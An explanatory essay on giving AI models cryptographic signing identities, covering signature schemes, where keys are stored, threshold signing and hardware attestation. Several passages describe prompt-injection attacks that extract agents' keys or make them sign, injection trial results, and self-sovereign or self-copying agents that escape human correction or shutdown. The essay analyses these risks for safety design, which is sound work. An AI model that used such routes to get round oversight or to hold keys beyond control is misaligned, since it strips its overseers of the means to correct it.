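# Cryptographic identity for AI systems whose weights can be copied or modified

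## What a digital signature proves, and why a model is an unusual signer

A digital signature is a short piece of data, computed from a message and a secret number, that anyone can check but only a holder of the secret number can produce. Software updates, bank transfers and secure websites depend on signatures. Cryptographic identity for AI systems is the attempt to extend signatures to AI models, so that a person who receives a message can check that a particular model produced it and hold that model to its promises. Cryptographers designed signatures for signers who can keep a secret, but a model's developer can read everything the model contains, including any secret number. The developer can also run as many copies of the model as the hardware allows, and retrain it later.

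Suppose an engineering firm wants an AI model to review a file of unreleased designs. Before the firm uploads the file, the model outputs a promise to keep the contents confidential until the end of 2028. The promise comes with a valid signature, and the firm stores both. How far the firm can rely on them depends partly on the mathematics of signatures, which is sound, and partly on facts about the signer that a signature does not contain.

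### Three operations and one guarantee

A signature scheme has three procedures. Key generation picks a random signing key and computes a matching verification key from it. The signer keeps the signing key (usually called the private key in technical documents) secret and publishes the verification key (the public key). Signing takes the signing key and a message and outputs a signature. Verification takes the verification key, the message and the signature, and outputs yes or no.

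The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the signature standards for American government agencies. Its *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024) defines a scheme called ML-DSA. In the middle-sized version, the verification key is 1,952 bytes, the signature 3,309 and the signing key 4,032. Instead of storing the full signing key, a signer can keep a 32-byte random seed and recompute the key from it. Anyone who copies the seed can sign as the keyholder from then on.

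NIST describes ML-DSA as similar in construction to an older scheme, Schnorr's, which is easier to follow. It needs a hash function, a procedure that turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length, such that in practice no one can find two inputs with the same fingerprint. It also needs a kind of arithmetic in which raising a number g to a power is easy and working back from the result to the power is not. The signing key is a secret number x, and the verification key is y = g^x. To sign a message, the signer

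- picks a fresh random number r and computes g^r;
- hashes g^r together with the message to get a number c;
- computes s = r − cx, and sends g^r and s as the signature.

The verifier recomputes c from the hash and checks that g^s · y^c equals g^r. The two are equal for an honest signer because g^(r−cx) · g^(xc) = g^r. A small example uses remainders after division by 23 and g = 2, whose powers repeat every 11 steps, so exponents work as remainders after division by 11. If x = 7, then y = 13. If the signer draws r = 5, then g^r = 9. Suppose the hash gives c = 3. Then s = 5 − 21 = −16, which reduces to 6. The verifier reduces 2^6 to 18 and 13^3 to 12, multiplies them to get 216, and finds the remainder 9, which equals g^r.

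A forger without x can pick any s and c and work out which value of g^r would satisfy the equation. But the hash of that value with the message would also have to equal the chosen c, and with keys of realistic size the odds of that are negligible. The random number r needs as much protection as x. If a signer uses the same r for two different messages, subtracting one s from the other leaves (c₂ − c₁)x, and anyone can solve for the signing key. This is a practical risk for software that can be restarted from a saved state, since two runs from the same state may draw the same r. NIST's default procedure guards against this by combining fresh randomness with the message and a stored secret value.

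Cryptographers want a signature scheme to resist forgery even when an adversary can choose what gets signed. As NIST states it for ML-DSA, an adversary who can get the honest party to sign arbitrary messages still cannot create one additional valid signature. This guarantee rules out only signatures made without the key. A signature obtained by persuading, tricking or ordering the keyholder is genuine, so a client who talks a model into signing a foolish promise has not forged a signature.

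### From a key to a party

When the firm's check succeeds, it learns that someone able to use the signing key ran the signing procedure on exactly this message. The check does not establish who that was. NIST notes that signatures are "most useful when bound to an identity", and relies on assurances outside the scheme to establish that binding.

The usual assurance that a verification key belongs to a given owner is a certificate, a statement of ownership signed by a certification authority, which is an organisation the verifier already trusts. Before issuing one, the authority should check who the applicant is and have them prove possession of the signing key, for instance by signing a message the authority has just made up. On a small scale, a witness can do the same job by watching a person generate the key pair and vouching for it afterwards. Physical possession can also link a key to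 its owner, as when someone carries a bank card whose chip holds a key. Each method relies on somebody's diligence or an object's location rather than on the key alone.

NIST's definitions do not exclude a model as a signer. An "entity" that signs may be a person, an organisation, a device or a process, and a running program is a process. A certification authority could already issue a certificate in a model's name, but proof of possession would not show that the model itself had used the key. It shows only that someone or something at the other end of the connection can use the key, which could be the model, its developer, the company that rents out the computers, or the program that relays messages.

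All of this assumes that the signature scheme is unbroken. If an attacker can compute the signing key from the verification key, a valid signature is no evidence of who signed, however carefully the holder guards the key.

This assumption came into question in December 2026. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, reported that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, but they wrote that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and include ML-DSA.

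Observers have so far had to infer which older schemes are weak from an advisory that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had issued three days earlier. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, by the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026), concludes from the agency's list of algorithms to look out for that 256-bit elliptic curves are likely broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Ed25519, a common signature scheme related to Schnorr's, uses such a curve. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) draws a less confident conclusion from the same list, because the agency's earlier guidance already specified the larger curve and the long RSA keys that the new advisory accepts as stopgaps.

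On either reading, a promise that has to last until the end of 2028 should be signed with ML-DSA or another post-quantum scheme. An attacker who learned in 2027 to compute old signing keys could forge a promise dated 2026, and the firm could not mathematically distinguish it from a real one. The certificate is signed too, so it needs the same protection. Valsorda points out that authentication becomes secure only once a verifier no longer trusts any vulnerable key.

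### What there is to identify

"The model" in the firm's example could refer to the weights, an instance or the agent software. The weights are learned numbers, stored in ordinary files, that together with the program that runs them determine how a model responds. An instance is one running copy, with its own conversation and memory, and a company can run thousands of instances from the same weights at once. An instance has no access to another's conversation unless a program, such as agent software, passes it on. Agent software is the conventional code around a model that feeds it inputs, stores its memory and carries out its actions. In the example, the model most likely produces only the words of the promise, and the agent software calls the signing procedure.

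Fine-tuning is further training, usually short and on narrower material, that changes a model's weights. An enclave is a hardware-isolated area of a computer, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter it. Several proposals keep the signing key in an enclave.

A developer can identify a set of weights by publishing the hash of the weight files, which is called a weight commitment. The hash fixes the weights without revealing them, and anyone who later obtains the files can check whether they match. Changing a single number among billions produces an unrelated hash, so the hash identifies a file well but a model's behavior poorly. For example, developers often store weights at lower precision so that the model costs less to run. This changes the hash, though the answers may hardly change. Conversely, new instructions from the agent software can make a cautious assistant reckless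 without changing the hash. A published hash also does not show which weights a company's servers are running when the firm's request arrives.

### A signature on a model and a signature by a model

Publishers already sign models by signing their files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, runs a project for this. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of its software, and two months later *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out the signature format. The publisher's software lists the hash of every file that belongs to the model, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model processes), and signs the list. The recipient checks the signature, recomputes the hashes from the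 files on disk and compares them with the list. The publisher can sign with a certificate, a bare key, or a service that ties a short-lived key to an existing login. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them in its NGC catalogue.

According to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, such a signature assures the recipient that nobody altered the files between the publisher's signing and the recipient's check. It gives no assurance about the model's performance, fairness or robustness, or about tampering before signing. An insider could alter the weights between the end of training and publication, so CoSAI advises producers to sign as early as they can. Anyone who fine-tunes or compresses the model must sign the new version. CoSAI also suggests combining the file hashes into one root hash, which, once signed, amounts to a weight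 commitment with the publisher's name attached. Other documents can then refer to the entire model by that single number.

In CoSAI's standard wording, the basic claim is that a model X has a certain hash, "as attested by identity A". A, a company or a person, signs a statement about X. In the firm's example, the model itself is the signer. A publisher's signature doesn't help there, because it covers the bytes of the model's files and not the words the model produces. The firm could hold a signed copy of the weights and still know nothing about where its confidentiality promise came from.

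Interest in signatures by models comes partly from AI safety research. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* considers the possibility that AI systems will develop goals their developers did not choose, and argues that people may then do better by trading with them than by fighting them. Trade requires each side to be able to believe the other. Forethought's draft policy covers the human side. A company would reserve special markers for statements to its models that it commits never to falsify, with narrow exceptions, and would let only designated staff use them.

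*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes deals in which AI systems promise to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and people promise to reward them. A reader, Mitchell Porter, objected in the discussion that this requires an agent whose identity and intentions persist for years, and Nardo agreed that the systems of 2025 were nothing like that. Nardo also came to think that most of the credibility in such deals would come from particular people's habit of keeping promises, and little from "the legal or cryptographic mechanism". That is plausible for the people's promises, since people have names and track records. An AI system could build up a track record too, but only if others can tell that they are dealing with the same system from one deal to the next, which requires some form of identity.

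Signatures are also useful in commerce. Agent software can order goods, book services and accept terms for a customer, and the seller wants a record that nobody can later disown. The customer's own key is often enough, because the customer is the party to the contract. A signature tied to the model itself becomes valuable when the other side cares which model made the commitment. For example, an engineering firm may have tested one model's discretion for weeks and not want to share its designs with a cheaper substitute.

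### Why the usual assumptions fail

NIST's standard requires that the private key stay secret and describes it as uniquely associated with its owner. A person can meet these conditions by keeping the key on a smart card. If a model holds a key in its memory or weights, the key is data on a machine the developer controls, and the developer can read it. Even without reading the key, the developer could control what the model sees and so stage a situation in which the model requests a signature.

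Copies cause a separate problem. Starting a second instance from the same weights and saved conversation takes little more than computing time. Suppose one instance signs a promise to keep the firm's information confidential. A copy started from the conversation as it stood before that promise might sign an agreement to give a competitor a summary of everything it reads. Both signatures verify under the same key. Each instance may be sincere, if that word applies to a model, because neither has any record of the other's commitment. A person who signed both documents would at least know that they conflict.

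NIST says one benefit of signatures is that a signatory "cannot easily repudiate the signature at a later time", which assumes that the signatory still exists then. By the end of 2028 the developer will probably have fine-tuned the weights, replaced them with a newer model, or put them in storage. The newer model may have the old one's key but not be inclined to keep its promise. Under Forethought's draft, the company would save the weights of every model it has deployed, which would allow it to compensate the model later. But a model in storage can't protect the designs, and by then the file may be in a different system's memory.

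Before the firm relies on the signed promise, then, it needs answers to four questions:

1. Who could have caused the signature? The model's own output may have triggered it, but an engineer with access to the key, a fault in the agent software or an outsider who manipulated the conversation could have had the same effect.
2. Which weights produced the message? The firm wants to know that the model it tested wrote the promise, and that no other model or human being did.
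3. Which copy signed, and what else has been promised? A promise of confidentiality is worth little if another instance with the same key has promised disclosure.
4. What is still bound at the end of 2028? Candidates include the weights, the instance, its successor and the company that runs them, and Forethought's researchers are themselves unsure which of these would count as the individual in a deal.

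When a person signs a message, the same person usually held the key, wrote the message, remembers it and will answer for it later. With a model, some of these can be true without the others. The developer might prove that the tested weights wrote a promise even though three of its engineers kept copies of the signing key. Or it might lock the key away from every employee but then, the following spring, replace the weights that made the promise.

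## Who can read the signing key, and who can make it sign

Someone who can read a signing key can copy it and sign any message on any computer, for as long as other people accept the key. Someone who cannot read the key may still be able to get signatures by sending messages to the device or program that holds it. The engineering firm with the confidentiality promise sees the same valid signature either way, so before it relies on the promise, it has to find out where the key is stored, who can read it and who can make it sign.

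### Keys on the provider's servers

In the simplest arrangement, the company that runs the model keeps the key and signs whatever the model outputs. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a scheme of this kind. It is an individual draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Internet-Drafts are valid for at most six months, and this one expired on 2 October 2026, but it is still a useful worked example.

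Sharif arranges the keys in three tiers. The provider keeps a root key, which lasts for years, in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and signs with them internally. The root key signs a model-signing key for each family of models. For each deployment, the model-signing key signs a statement naming the weight commitment and a short-lived inference key. The inference key signs every output, together with the weight commitment, the time, a running number and a hash of the user's input. The firm could follow these signatures from its promise back to the root key.

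Every statement in the chain comes from the provider, however. Sharif warns that an attacker who obtains the root key can forge the entire chain, and the provider can do the same without an attack. Sharif sets an explicit hardware standard only for the root key. If a deployment keeps its inference key in ordinary memory, its administrators can read that key.

For some purposes this doesn't matter. One of Sharif's aims is to stop a provider from denying an output later, and a signature with the provider's key does that no matter who wrote the text. The firm could hold the provider to the promise, but it could not conclude that the model had made it. Flores (2026), in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, complains that attribution today depends on what the serving company chooses to say afterwards. He proposes a seal in which the provider signs its own identity and the model's identifier.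 The seal makes the provider's account harder to change later, but the account still comes from the provider.

Outsiders can also make the key sign, because anyone with access to the service can get signed outputs for inputs of their choice. Sharif calls this a "signing oracle" attack. A customer could ask the model to repeat a sentence word for word, and the server would sign the sentence. Sharif's defences are a limit on the number of requests and the hash of the input. The hash helps only a reader who also has the input and can see that the model was repeating given text.

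The draft suits quick checks better than promises that last for years. Under it, providers should replace inference keys at least monthly and take old ones off the public list after about 30 days. If a provider announces that a key has leaked, customers must reject every output signed with it, so a provider that regretted a promise could get out of it by revoking the key. Sharif also chose signatures on the P-256 curve, acknowledged that they would not withstand quantum computers, and left post-quantum schemes to a later revision.

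A signature in an agent protocol may not identify the agent that acted. *HDP* (2026), for example, records which person authorised a task as agents pass it along. In its first version, the issuer's key signs every step, so a signature shows only that the issuer recorded the step. The planned second version ties keys to individual agents, which raises the problem of where an agent can keep its key.

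### Keys in the model's prompt or memory

A developer can give the agent the key by writing it into the prompt (the text the model receives before it answers) or into a file the agent can open. The key is then about as private as the rest of the conversation. The developer can read it, and so can the cloud company if its staff have access to the layer beneath the customer's operating system, where weights and conversations are visible as plain text (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026, *When Agents Handle Secrets*).

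Strangers may also be able to read the signing key through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, cite OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework that lost private keys to a single malicious email in under five minutes. They examined three common ways to store keys: plain files, software vaults that hand over the key on request, and containers that receive the key only while running. In all three, the raw key is at some point in memory that software can read. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) adds that the controls protecting such secrets are often ones "that the agent itself can be talked out of".

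### Keys in hardware

Sambrook and Sovio propose generating the key inside a hardware module or similar chip and never letting it out. The agent's software receives only a reference to the key and the finished signatures. Nobody can read the key, barring physical attacks and a compromised operating system, which Sambrook and Sovio leave aside.

The module will still sign whatever arrives through a valid session, and it cannot distinguish a request the operator wanted from one planted by a malicious email. Security engineers call a component with real authority that acts for the wrong party a confused deputy. Sambrook and Sovio therefore put several checks in front of the module. If the operator knows in advance exactly what the agent should sign, they register the document's hash before the agent starts reading anything, and the software rejects any other document. Otherwise, a second model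 compares the request with the user's original instruction, and then a person has to approve it.

They tested this in 144 trials on three models that tend to follow injected instructions. Attacks succeeded in 18.1% of trials without the checks and in none with all of them. But the second model contributed less than that suggests, because it approved the substitute document in all 60 trials where the attacker gave the document a plausible name, such as one marking it as the final approved contract. The guarantee therefore came from the registered hash or the person.

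Sambrook and Sovio's rules are awkward for a model that is supposed to make its own promises. The model composes the firm's confidentiality promise during the conversation, so no one can register its hash beforehand. Under these rules a person would have to approve the promise, and the signature would then reflect that person's decision at least as much as the model's. The *Agent Authenticator* design also combines hardware-held keys with mandates that a person signs and approval for individual actions. Both designs are sensible for an agent that works for somebody, but they are meant to bind the person, and the firm wanted to bind the model.

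### Keys in an enclave

An enclave can hold the agent software and, on suitable hardware, the model, along with a key that only the program inside can use. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that generate and seal their own keys this way, so that not even the person who deployed an agent can extract its keys or sign in its place. Its example is Spore.fun, launched in 2024, where agents hold their own cryptocurrency wallets and social-media accounts and create successor agents.

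If the hardware works as intended, the enclave's operator cannot read the key. However, Forough and colleagues point out that an agent's outside storage, document search and online tools are wholly or partly outside the protected boundary. The operator may therefore be able to choose what the model reads, and so influence what it agrees to sign.

### Identifiers that name a key

Decentralized identifiers (DIDs), a format standardised by the World Wide Web Consortium, give an agent a name that does not depend on a central registry. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a DID is an address that leads to a document listing the subject's verification keys, and that the subject proves that it owns the DID by signing with the matching signing key. DIDs suit software that people start and retire quickly on platforms with no common registrar.

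A DID identifies the key that controls an identity, but not what is using the key. The key could be in any of the places described so far, and the intended model, a different model or a person could be using it. Ramil and colleagues describe an operator who registers a valid DID, builds up a good reputation and then secretly swaps in a malicious model, while the DID remains valid. Adding the model's hash to the DID document does not solve this, because the hash is only a description that someone else has vouched for. Their framework adds checks on the agent's behavior and a signed delegation from a person who accepts liability, so that an injured party has someone to pursue whichever model was running.

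### Splitting the key among three holders

Threshold signing divides a key into shares so that a set number of holders can sign together but fewer cannot. For example, the developer, the model's enclave and an outside trustee, such as a law firm, could each hold one share, and any two of them could sign.

The method works because it takes two points to determine a straight line. In the small Schnorr example, the signing key was x = 7, and exponents were reduced to their remainders after division by 11. With a random slope, say 3, each holder gets the height of the line 7 + 3t at a different value of t. At t = 1 the developer gets 10. At t = 2 the enclave gets 13, which reduces to 2. At t = 3 the trustee gets 16, which reduces to 5. The key is the height at t = 0. Any two holders can compute it, but a single share fits every possible key equally well. The developer and the enclave, for example,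 double the developer's share and subtract the enclave's, which gives 20 − 2 = 18, and this reduces to 7.

The holders can sign without reassembling the key. The developer and the enclave each draw a random number, say 4 and 1, and publish g^4 and g^1. Their product is g^5 = 9, as before, so the hash gives c = 3. The developer computes 4 − 3·20 = −56, which reduces to 10. The enclave computes 1 − 3·(−2) = 7. The results add up to 17, which reduces to 6, the same s that a single holder of the key produced in the original example. A practical protocol needs extra steps to guard against holders who choose their random numbers dishonestly. It also has the holders generate their shares jointly, because a developer that creates the whole key and then splits it can keep a copy. ML-DSA is harder to split than Schnorr's scheme because its signing procedure sometimes discards an attempt and starts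 again.

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes the benefits for agents that handle money on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. A thief who breaks into the agent's computer gets only one share, which gives the other holders time to replace it. In the two-of-three example, a rogue engineer who copies the developer's share cannot sign alone either, and if the trustee goes out of business the other two can continue. What the scheme leaves open depends on which two holders cooperate:

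- The developer and the trustee can sign without the model.
- The developer and the enclave can sign whenever the developer gets the model to agree, and the developer controls what the model reads.
- The enclave and the trustee can sign against the developer's wishes.

The firm cannot tell from the signature which pair made it, because the result is an ordinary signature under one verification key. If the firm wants assurance that the model took part, every signature must require the enclave's share and one of the other two. But then if the enclave fails and its share is lost, nobody can use the key again.

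### Getting a signature by trying again

Even if the key sits in an enclave where nobody can read it, and signs only when the model agrees, the developer can start the model from the same saved state many times and keep only a run in which it agrees. The runs differ because language models usually pick their words partly at random.

If the model agrees to sign with probability p in each run, the chance that it refuses n times in a row is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one signature is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a model that agrees once in 1,000 runs, the developer has a 50% chance of getting a signature within 693 runs, and the chance within 5,000 runs is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%. For a model that agrees once in a million runs, the chance within 5,000 runs is only 0.5%, but it reaches 99.3% after about five million runs.

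The formula assumes that the developer asks in the same way each time. A developer could instead vary the wording, the supposed circumstances or the model's stored memories to look for a version that the model accepts more often, so 5,000 runs probably overestimates the effort a determined developer would need.

The signature is also poor evidence of a model's willingness if the developer can rerun the model until it signs. Suppose a willing model signs the promise in 90% of runs and a reluctant one in 0.1%. If the firm knew that the developer had run the model once, a signature would be 900 times as likely from the willing model as from the reluctant one. If the developer had up to 5,000 tries, either model would almost certainly sign, and the firm would learn almost nothing from the signature about which model it was dealing with. A person can also give in after many requests, but remembers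 the earlier ones and can complain about them. A model restarted from a saved state has no memory of the earlier requests.

Detecting selection requires someone other than the developer to count the runs. The running number in Sharif's draft does not provide an independent count, because the provider operates the server and can run the model elsewhere without signing anything. A trustee that is asked for its share only after the model agrees would never learn of the refusals. The trustee would have to authorise each run before it began, and the enclave would have to be unable to start without that authorisation.

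The ability to deceive a model strengthens the developer's position further. *Being honest with AIs*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, notes that people control an AI system's memories and inputs and already test such systems on all kinds of made-up scenarios, so a system has good reason to distrust what it is told. A model asked to sign a promise often cannot tell whether the request is real. If it takes the request for a test, it might sign something reckless or refuse a fair offer.

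Redwood Research suggests that the company together adopt three measures: not deceiving its models about deals, compensating them for harm they suffer by helping it, and announcing an "honesty string", a piece of text reserved for truthful messages, like the markers in Forethought's draft policy. The company would filter the string out of everyone else's messages. Cryptography looks like a more natural solution, since the model could know a verification key and trust only messages signed with the matching signing key. But Redwood Research knows of no scheme that a language model could check unaided while processing text, so the model would have to rely on an outside program to verify signatures and trust that nobody had tampered with it. That seems right for now. Either way, the model depends on the company's conduct, and the filter would not stop the company itself from misusing the string.

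### The "sole control" standard

European law has a standard for the relationship between a signer and a key. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS, governs electronic signatures. Its Article 26, *Requirements for advanced electronic signatures*, sets four conditions for a signature of the "advanced" kind:

- it links uniquely to the signatory;
- it can identify the signatory;
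- the signatory can "with a high level of confidence" use the signing key under their sole control;
- any later change to the signed data is detectable.

A signer can have sole control of a key that someone else stores. In remote signing, a service company keeps the key and the signer activates it remotely. ETSI's *Policy and security requirements for trust service providers* (2024), a specification from a European standards body, requires the company to use trustworthy systems and strict procedures to ensure that the key is used only under the signer's control. iTeh Standards' *Trustworthy Systems Supporting Server Signing*, a catalogue entry for a related European standard, describes a signature activation module that runs in a tamper-protected environment and controls the key. The module uses activation data that the signer holds or supplies, possibly including a code from their phone,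 to ensure that the key signs only for its owner.

The law allows the company to back up the key if it protects the copies as well as the original and makes only as many as it needs to keep the service running. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1567* makes the ETSI specification the reference for certified services of this kind from 19 August 2027.

A model cannot be a signatory under eIDAS, which defines a signatory as a natural person. A company can instead create an electronic seal, which requires the key to be under its "control" rather than its "sole control". A provider's signature on its model's outputs is closest to a seal, and it makes the provider the author.

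Remote signing seems well suited to a model, since a module could hold the key while the model holds only the activation data. But if that data is in the model's memory, the developer can read it and use it to activate the key. If it is in an enclave, the developer cannot read it but still chooses the model's inputs.

A single deception does not necessarily show that a model lacks sole control of its key. A person who signs a contract because of a lie has still used a key under their sole control, and eIDAS leaves the contract's validity to other law. By the same argument, an enclave that nobody else can operate would satisfy the standard, however misleading the developer's messages were. But a developer can also return a model to the moment before a refusal and ask again, which no one can do to a person. It is hard to claim "a high level of confidence" in the model's control when the developer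 can get a signature 99.3% of the time by paying for 5,000 runs. Sole control for a model would need limits on reruns as well as a hidden key.

### Whether an AI should have sole control

Even if engineers could close those gaps, it is not obvious that they should. The argument for closing them is credibility. While a developer can sign for its model, the model's promise is only as credible as the developer's, so the signature gives no extra assurance to an outsider who wants to make a deal with the model, perhaps because they do not trust the company. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) reports interviews with people who build "self-sovereign" agents, which hold their own keys and act without human intervention once launched. The builders' reasons included privacy, resistance to censorship and community ownership. Supporters hope such agents can manage investments or help run online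 organisations without the errors and corruption of human managers.

The argument against locking an agent and its signing key in an enclave is that people lose the means to correct the system. Hu and colleagues note that secure hardware can guarantee that an agent runs untampered, but the language model inside still makes errors, invents facts and falls for manipulation. The enclave also protects a flawed or hijacked agent from correction, especially if there is no way to switch it off. If a malicious email persuades such an agent to sign away its funds, nobody else can revoke its authority to sign.

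In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) imagine agents that earn money, rent their own computers and copy themselves to new ones. A family of copies survives when new copies start faster than people shut old ones down. So that courts could still compensate victims, Qu and colleagues suggest that authorities should be able to freeze or seize an agent's funds, and that those who enable or profit from the agent should remain liable. Freezing the funds would be difficult if only the agent had any power over the key. The agent would not keep sole control of its keys either, because it passes them to each new copy, and every copy can then sign for the family.

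*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a cryptocurrency wallet lets an AI agent trade without approval, but operators can still shut down the model or the servers. The power to sign as the AI is separate from the power to stop it, and a good arrangement could give them to different parties, so that the developer can stop the AI but not sign as it.

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* describes a policy service that holds one of the shares needed to sign and withholds it from any transaction that breaks the rules. *AESP* (2026) proposes agents that trade at machine speed but stay cryptographically bound to limits that people set. If every signature needs both the enclave's share and an overseer's, the overseer can block a signature but cannot make one alone. This seems better than sole control while models remain as easy to mislead as Sambrook and Sovio's trials suggest.

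A developer with a veto over the model's signatures can rerun the model and approve only the promises it likes, so someone independent would have to count the runs or hold the veto instead. A veto also weakens promises that need a later signature more than those that don't. If the model had promised to pay the firm in 2028, the developer could refuse to approve the payment. The model's confidentiality promise to the firm needs no further signature, so the veto does not affect it once it is made.

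## Tying a key to particular weights with hardware attestation

An enclave can keep a signing key out of the developer's hands, but the engineering firm sees only the matching verification key. The firm cannot tell from that key whether the signing key is in an enclave, which program uses it, or which weights the program runs. Hardware attestation addresses this problem by using a secret key that the processor's maker puts in each chip. The hardware uses this key to sign a statement identifying the program running in the enclave, and anyone who trusts the maker can check the statement remotely.

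Intel's older enclave technology, SGX, protects one program at a time. Its newer one, TDX, protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. AMD sells something similar. Virtual machines suit language models better because developers can run their usual software in them without rewriting it. The word "enclave" covers both.

### From loading the code to checking the key

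1. The operator loads the code into the enclave: an operating system, the software that runs the model, and the agent software.
2. The hardware hashes this code. The resulting hash is called the measurement.
3. The program starts, reads the weights from disk and computes their weight commitment.
4. The program generates a key pair from random numbers. The signing key stays in the enclave's memory, which the processor encrypts.
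5. The firm draws a fresh random number, called a challenge, and sends it to the program.
6. The program hashes the verification key, the weight commitment and the challenge together. It puts the result in a field of the attestation that programs may fill as they like.
7. The hardware signs the measurement and this field.

The signed statement is

A = Sign_H(m, c, d), with d = Hash(V, W, n)

where H is the hardware's attestation key, m is the measurement, c describes the hardware's configuration, and d is the free data field. V is the verification key, W the weight commitment and n the challenge. Intel's data field holds 64 bytes, which is too few for a 1,952-byte ML-DSA verification key but enough for a hash, so the program sends V and W alongside the attestation.

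The firm first follows the certificates from H up to a root certificate that the chip maker publishes. It then compares m with the measurement it expects and checks c for outdated firmware and for a debugging mode that would let the operator inspect the enclave. In normal operation, breakpoints and traces do not work inside an enclave, as Anthropic notes in a paper on running models in enclaves. Finally, the firm recomputes d from V, W and its own challenge. If everything matches and the hardware is sound, the program with measurement m generated the key pair and loaded the weights W.

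The data field must contain both V and n. Including V prevents the operator from using one genuine enclave to answer challenges while serving customers from an ordinary computer, because the ordinary computer cannot sign with the matching key. Including n prevents the operator from replaying an old attestation, perhaps from before someone found a flaw in the firmware.

If the developer publishes the source code and a build process that always gives the same output, the firm can compile the code and compute the expected measurement m itself. Otherwise it needs an auditor. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from an industry body that sets hardware-security standards, points out that a software hash means little until somebody ties it to an audit or to public code. It also recommends a public log of released software whose entries nobody can edit afterwards. Such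 a log doesn't prove that anyone read the code, but it stops an operator from running a malicious version and then hiding it.

Reading the code matters because attestation identifies the program that generated the signing key but doesn't show whether that program keeps the key inside the enclave. The hardware would also attest to a program that generated a key in the enclave and then printed it to a log file.

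On Intel's TDX, the operator's software helps to produce the attestation but cannot alter it. As *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes, the processor adds a checksum to the measurement and data field, using a secret that no software can read. The operator's software carries this report to a separate "quoting enclave", which verifies the checksum and then signs the report.

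The firm also has to consider the signature scheme at each link. Intel's standard attestation software has long signed with the P-256 curve, one of the 256-bit curves that Valsorda considers suspect. An ML-DSA key inside the enclave is no help if an attacker can forge its attestation. If the firm checks the attestation before attackers can forge it, the firm can still rely on the result, but a stored copy will be weak evidence in a dispute in 2028.

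### Keeping the key through a restart

So far the signing key exists only in memory and disappears when the power fails. With sealed storage, a program can save it on an ordinary disk. The processor derives an encryption key from a secret in the chip and the enclave's measurement, and the program uses it to encrypt the signing key. After a restart, only the same program on the same chip can obtain that encryption key and decrypt the file. If the chip fails, the signing key is lost. A software update changes the measurement, so the updated program can't decrypt the signing key either unless someone plans for the update.

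To avoid the trouble with updates, SGX can derive the encryption key from the identity of the company that signed the program rather than from the measurement. Every later program from that company can then open the file, but the company could also write a program that opens the file and prints the signing key. A firm that wants to rule this out has to check which option the code uses. Sealing also does not show whether a file is the latest version, so an operator can give the program an older one.

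The alternative is to keep the secret on a separate server, which releases it only to an enclave whose attestation shows an approved measurement. Tinfoil (2026), a company that rents out models running in enclaves, offers this for customers with private weights. The customer encrypts the disk that holds the weights and gives the decryption key only to the attested enclave, so Tinfoil cannot read them. A signing key could reach a replacement machine this way. But whoever runs the server has the key and decides which measurements to approve, so if the developer runs it, the developer still controls the key. A trustee could run the server instead, or hold one of the shares in a threshold scheme. The server also has to limit how many enclaves receive the key, or several copies of the model will be able to sign with it.

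### Why the weights need separate treatment

The measurement covers what the operator loads at launch. The program reads the weights later, from a disk that the operator controls, so the measurement alone would be the same for any weights. In the protocol above, the program therefore hashes the weights after starting and reports W in the data field.

Tinfoil's method, Modelwrap, puts the expected hash of the weights into the start-up instructions. The measurement m covers these instructions, so changing the weights changes m itself. Modelwrap uses dm-verity, a Linux component that checks every read from the disk against that hash and returns an error if the data differ. According to Tinfoil, the enclave starts the kernel (the core of the operating system), checks the configuration file, sets up the checks on the weights, and only then starts the service that customers use. Anyone can check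 the hash of an open model against the published files, but for private models outsiders can check only that the weights are the same as last time.

Large models also take a long time to hash. SHA-256, a standard hash function, normally processes a file from beginning to end, so extra processor cores do not speed it up. Chantasantitam and colleagues needed about 27 seconds to hash a 15-gigabyte model, or roughly 0.55 gigabytes per second. At that speed, 1 terabyte takes about 30 minutes.

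Dividing the weights into blocks removes this bottleneck because different cores can hash different blocks. Tinfoil's scheme uses 4,096-byte blocks, so 1 terabyte makes about 244 million of them. The software hashes each block to 32 bytes, then joins the hashes in groups of 128 and hashes each group, repeating this until a single root hash remains, which takes four rounds. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and its root serves as the weight commitment. Sixty-four cores running at 0.55 gigabytes per second each would hash a terabyte in under half a minute. The disk would then become the limit, since a disk that delivers 10 gigabytes per second needs 100 seconds to read a terabyte.

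With the tree, the program can also check one block without reading the others, by hashing the block and then the four groups on the path to the root. For 1 terabyte of weights, the tree takes up about 8 gigabytes, or 0.8%, which matches the overhead Tinfoil measured. Loading weights from a fast disk took about 80% longer with the checks. This delay occurs once, usually when the server starts, and does not slow later answers.

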